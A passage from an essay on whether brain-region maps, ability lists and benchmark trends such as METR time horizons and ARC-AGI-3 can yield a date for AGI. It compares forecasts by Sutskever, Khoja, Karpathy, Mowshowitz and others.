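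The sceptics' case is strong if AGI arrives within the next two decades. Schons's date for a human emulation is later than the updated forecasts discussed earlier, which put transformative AI at around 2030 or 2040. Someone who expects AGI in the 2080s should think emulation more likely to come first. A long pause in AI development would also give emulation researchers more time. Much more funding might speed up their work, since the report estimates that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

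Brain mapping could contribute to AGI before anyone can emulate a complete human brain. If Byrnes is right that human intelligence has a fairly simple learning algorithm at its core, researchers might work out that algorithm from partial maps and experiments.

### Why a missing emulation says little about AGI

A human brain emulation that could learn and do the cognitive tasks people do would be an AGI. It would show directly that a machine can perform human-level computation, whereas the argument from physics supports this only by inference. An emulation that ran for a few seconds with fixed connections would prove much less.

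The lack of an emulation is much weaker evidence in the other direction. Engineers can't yet faithfully emulate a worm with 300 neurons, but they have built systems that write software and solve olympiad mathematics problems. They didn't have to copy a nervous system first to match some of what brains can do.

Almost anyone would also expect there to be no human emulation in 2026, regardless of when AGI arrives. Suppose someone gives equal odds to AGI arriving around 2030 and around 2080, and puts the chance of having no human emulation by 2026 at 99% if the earlier date is right and 99.9% if the later one is. Learning that there is no emulation raises their probability of the later date only from 50% to 50.2%.

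Progress in brain emulation would matter more if other approaches to AI stalled. Copying a brain would then be one of the few remaining routes to AGI, and the expected date of emulation would be a rough, late estimate of when AGI would arrive, uncertain by several decades.

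## Can a list of matched regions be turned into a date for AGI?

The argument from regions ends by turning a number of gaps into a number of years. That step needs five further assumptions:

- AGI needs every item on the list.
- The list leaves out nothing that AGI needs.
- Somebody knows how fast each gap is closing.
- Somebody knows how the gaps depend on one another, since one advance may close several of them.
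- Somebody knows how long it will take to make the finished parts work together.

If all five hold, the calculation is short. Let T₁ to Tₙ be the dates when engineers close the n gaps, and let J be the time they need to join the parts:

date of AGI = latest of (T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + J

The date depends on the gap that takes longest to close, not on how many gaps there are. If a list has two gaps, one closing in 3 years and the other in 25, AGI is at least 25 years away. If another list has eight gaps that will all close within 3 years, AGI could be much nearer, even though there are more gaps.

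A region-to-AI map lists brain regions and gives a rating of AI on each at one moment. It relies on the assumptions that AGI needs every item and that the list is complete. A single map doesn't show how fast AI is improving, and comparing an old map with a new one doesn't show this reliably, because different people made the published maps using different standards. The maps also leave out the time needed to combine the parts. That could be close to zero if developers train one model on text, images and sound together, or many years if they follow a plan like Yamakawa's, in which combining the components is a separate milestone.

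### Ten functions at 90% each

Dependence between the gaps can matter more than any single rating. Suppose AGI needs ten functions, and engineers have a 90% chance of matching each one by 2035. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of matching all of them is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

If a single advance would settle all ten, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is 90%.

In an intermediate case, there is an 80% chance of a general advance that would let engineers match all ten functions, and without it they have an independent 50% chance of matching each one. Each function still has a 90% chance of being matched (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), but the chance of matching all ten is now about 80%. That chance could even be zero with each function still at 90%, if developers always ran out of money after matching nine functions and each function was equally likely to be the one left unmatched.

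All of these cases fit the same list with the same ten ratings, so we can't use the list to determine which one is right. The choice of rows matters here too, because twenty independent functions at 90% each would together give only 12%.

### Reaching the same result another way

An unmatched region is a barrier only if AGI needs what the region does and can't get it another way. People read by sight, or by touch in Braille, for example, but a language model receives text directly as tokens. Burnell and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of perception that people don't have, and ask only that an AGI understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. GPT-3 had no vision, so a map could fairly have marked its occipital lobe as missing, but it could still answer questions about written documents.

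The definition of AGI can also remove a row from the list. *A Definition of AGI* leaves out movement and touch because it is meant to measure mental abilities rather than physical ones. Under that definition, most of what the maps credit to the cerebellum is irrelevant. Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot, so the same gap could count on their list.

Some substitutes, which *A Definition of AGI* calls "capability contortions", work only up to a point. One is putting a whole project into a model's context window because the model can't form lasting memories. This works for an afternoon, but it gets expensive and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. Another is using a search engine to make up for unreliable recall. Search can find a published fact, but it doesn't give the model a memory of its own dealings with a particular person.

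The two frameworks disagree somewhat about how to treat such substitutes. *A Definition of AGI* tries to test the underlying abilities, so that strength in one doesn't mask weakness in another. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate a whole system with its built-in tools, though they accept that a test of historical memory is pointless if the system can look up the answers. If AGI is defined by performance, using a substitute matters only where the substitute fails, so the useful test is a task long or unusual enough to make it fail.

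Emotion is a harder case. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, discussed it in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggested that emotions act as part of a value function, the running estimate of future reward in temporal-difference learning. He also said that a system without a value function can learn everything that a system with one can, only more slowly. If he is right, an empty row for emotion would mean that AGI takes longer to train, but it wouldn't prevent AGI.

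### What a full list could miss

Matching every region on the list would not be enough to show that AGI had arrived. Sutskever's main complaint about current models was that they "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that what they learn in one situation carries over poorly to others. He gave the example of a model that does very well on difficult programming tests, yet introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

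Sutskever compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would probably have the better career. He said models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every competition problem they can find and then create more. He suspected that developers also design training exercises with well-known tests in mind, which raises test scores more than general ability.

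People also need far less practice than neural networks do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution may explain part of this, since vision and movement have mattered to animals for hundreds of millions of years. It is a weaker explanation for how quickly people learn mathematics and programming, which are recent. Sutskever concluded that people probably have a better general method of learning as well as useful built-in knowledge.

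A map of brain regions has no obvious row for a method of learning quickly. The cortex, cerebellum and basal ganglia all learn, and the hippocampus helps to store new experiences, so learning quickly may depend on something they share or on how they interact. An engineer could match every region's adult performance with a network that needed a thousand times as much training. Every region on the map would then be marked as matched, but the system would still struggle in its first week at an unfamiliar job.

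Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends, raises a similar problem. Sutskever argued that by some common uses of the term, "a human being is not an AGI", because people lack most of the knowledge that jobs require and learn it as they go. He would rather build something like an extremely able 15-year-old, who could then learn to be a doctor or a programmer. That system would score low on a list of finished skills before it had learned a job.

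His remarks call for some skepticism because he was raising money for a company whose selling point is a different technical approach, which he declined to describe. He also sounded more confident in 2023, when he said the transformer could obviously get to AGI, than in 2025, when he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". The two statements can both be true, since a network design might be adequate even if the usual way of training it isn't. Results since the 2025 prediction have been mixed.

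### Lists of abilities

Some researchers avoid the problem of brain regions by listing mental abilities instead. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each of the paper's ten domains is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

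| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule from examples | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reverse a list after adding a number to it | 2 | 4 |
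| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a photograph | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a picture or sound | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scores offer some evidence about whether the gaps depend on each other. Seven domains improved between the two models, so the gaps don't close one at a time. But three domains didn't improve, which counts against the idea that one advance would close every gap.

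The total score can mislead in the same way as a count of regions. A system could score 90 overall with a zero for storing memories, which *A Definition of AGI* compares to amnesia. The paper therefore recommends publishing the whole profile of scores, and it likens a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. It also notes that equal weighting is only one reasonable choice.

Google DeepMind's list also has ten faculties, but not the same ten. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight. Mathematics, literacy and speed have no separate entries, although Burnell and colleagues want researchers to measure speed. *A Definition of AGI* has no separate domain for metacognition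 and spreads social ability across several domains.

So two careful groups, both starting from research on human cognition, disagree about what the parts are. Burnell and colleagues present their ten faculties only as a hypothesis. They expect that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines will have abilities outside the list. The method behind Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is also limited because it detects abilities that vary between people. It could miss something that nearly every healthy person does equally well, even if that ability is difficult for machines.

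Burnell and colleagues would give the same tests to people and an AI system, then report what percentage of people the system beats in each faculty, rather than adding up points. They illustrate this with three imaginary systems and don't score a real one. Good tests are still scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, it also launched a competition to create some.

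One of their hypothetical systems scores above the human median in all ten faculties, a standard most people would presumably fail. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 (0.5^10) would meet it. The true share is larger because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others.

Like brain maps, ability lists don't include dates for AGI. Their advantage is that a test can show that a system has failed, whereas an assessor using a label such as "prefrontal cortex" has to decide what would count as failure.

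### Dating the gaps

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) tried to add the dates in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Adam Khoja had helped write *A Definition of AGI*. For each domain in which GPT-5 lost points, the two judged whether the advance needed was ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024, or a still larger change on the scale of the transformer.

Some of the gaps between AI and people have been measured. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people averaged 88.9%. The models gained 27 points in 15 months. At the same pace, closing the remaining 18 points would take another 10 months.

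The gaps also affected one another. Models scored much higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text descriptions, with gains of 15 to 40 points among the leading models. Part of the apparent weakness in reasoning was therefore a weakness in vision, and better vision should raise both scores. A map with separate rows for the occipital lobe and the prefrontal cortex would not show this connection.

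Other gaps had no useful trend to extrapolate. On a test that asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage. Khoja and Hiscott thought memory storage needed one standard breakthrough and the rest needed ordinary engineering.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he said newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. The threshold is sensible, because a system that loses fewer than 5 points in total must earn more than half the points in every domain. But the date depends heavily on how soon somebody solves continual learning, which can't be worked out from the list. His date is a personal judgement based on how quickly researchers have solved other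 problems.

### What the trends measure

Another approach skips the list and measures how performance changes over time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives them tasks that people have also attempted. It then estimates each system's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the system succeeds half the time. A simple version of the underlying curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

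where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1 and the horizon is 16 hours, the system completes 80% of four-hour tasks.

METR's January 2026 table lists time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released nine months apart. By May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the longest that METR's tasks could reliably measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

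To get an AGI date from this trend, a forecaster has to choose a task length, because no definition of AGI in common use sets one. One choice is a working year of about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, systems would reach that length 28 months after the 16-hour result, in the second half of 2028. If each takes seven months, METR's earlier estimate, they would reach it in 2030.

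Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption worked fairly well outside the 2-to-30-minute range.

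A bigger concern is the kind of task. Developers can train models with rewards wherever a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and said the measurements were getting harder to make. According to Newsroom America, the update added longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. These results fit Sutskever's claim that skill on checkable problems doesn't carry over easily to judgement.

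Records of real work support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents finish the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models.

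*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, uses company data like these to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison isn't exact, because the tasks differ and researchers may hand over harder work as agents improve. Still, a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is far short of a 16-hour horizon. But that rate has doubled in seven months, so Naam's evidence is stronger against the current level on METR's chart than against rapid progress.

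ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to what Sutskever says is missing. It puts a system in unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as testing novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the highest score among leading models was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

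That is remarkable progress in six months, and it makes it hard to claim flatly that models can't adapt to new situations. But a game is short, so the test doesn't show whether a system could keep what it learned and build on it over a year in a job.

### When one gap helps to close the others

Trends can also speed up if AI helps to build better AI. METR spent part of August, September and October 2026 inside Anthropic looking for evidence of this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure.

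If the remaining gaps would take ten years to close at the old rate, doubling the rate would cut this to five. Across the range of 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, the time falls to between 7.7 and 3.3 years. A map of regions does not show this effect because it treats programming as at most one function among many, but a system that programs well may shorten the wait for all the others.

Outsiders can't check the estimate properly. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it was. But automating more of the research could speed up progress further.

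### Forecasts and their definitions

Several forecasters moved their dates earlier after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. He thinks the news from Anthropic shouldn't have surprised people who had followed the companies' earlier statements.

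These forecasts refer to quite different achievements:

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Andrej Karpathy, October 2025 | A system can do any economically valuable task as well as a person | About ten years |
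| Adam Khoja, October 2025 | A public model scores above 95 on the ten domains | 50% by the end of 2028, 80% by the end of 2030 |
| Ilya Sutskever, November 2025 | A system can learn as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027; likely at least close by the end of 2028 without a slowdown |

The two survey answers are 69 years apart, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. The respondents may have pictured different things or responded to the wording. The survey is also three years old, and they hadn't seen reasoning models when they answered.

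The definition even affects whether AGI is already here. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" compares AI with skilled people, which Todd defends in *Do we already have AGI?* because employers don't hire people at random. On that scale, current systems had reached "emerging" but not "competent" AGI. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years.

None of these forecasters got a date by counting brain regions. Karpathy is the best test of this because he compared AI with the brain part by part in the same interview in which he gave his ten-year forecast. But he said the ten years came from his sense, after about 15 years in the field, of how long problems like these take to solve.

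Most of the dates also assume that developers keep working toward AGI. Mowshowitz points out that a pause, or an agreement to slow down, would delay AGI. A list of abilities can't predict whether either will happen.

### What a map is still good for

A map of brain regions can show that a claim to have reached AGI is premature. If a definition of AGI includes remembering new experiences for months, a system that can't do that by any means isn't an AGI, whatever it scores on other tests. Showing this requires only one necessary ability and a fair test of it, without a complete list of abilities or an estimate of how fast AI is progressing.

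A map can also help researchers decide what to test next. To fill in rows such as smell or hunger, people have to decide whether their idea of AGI includes a body, feelings or drives of its own, which many forecasts leave vague. Researchers can also replace a question with no clear answer, such as whether AI has matched the hippocampus, with one they can test, such as whether a system can find its way through a building it saw last week.

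Engineers can also get ideas from a map. When a system keeps failing at something people do easily, the brain has at least one way to do it. The hippocampus and cortex appear to store memories at different speeds, which is a reasonable design to try for a model that forgets. If it works, the gap may close sooner than expected, though ordinary training could solve the problem first and make the design unnecessary.
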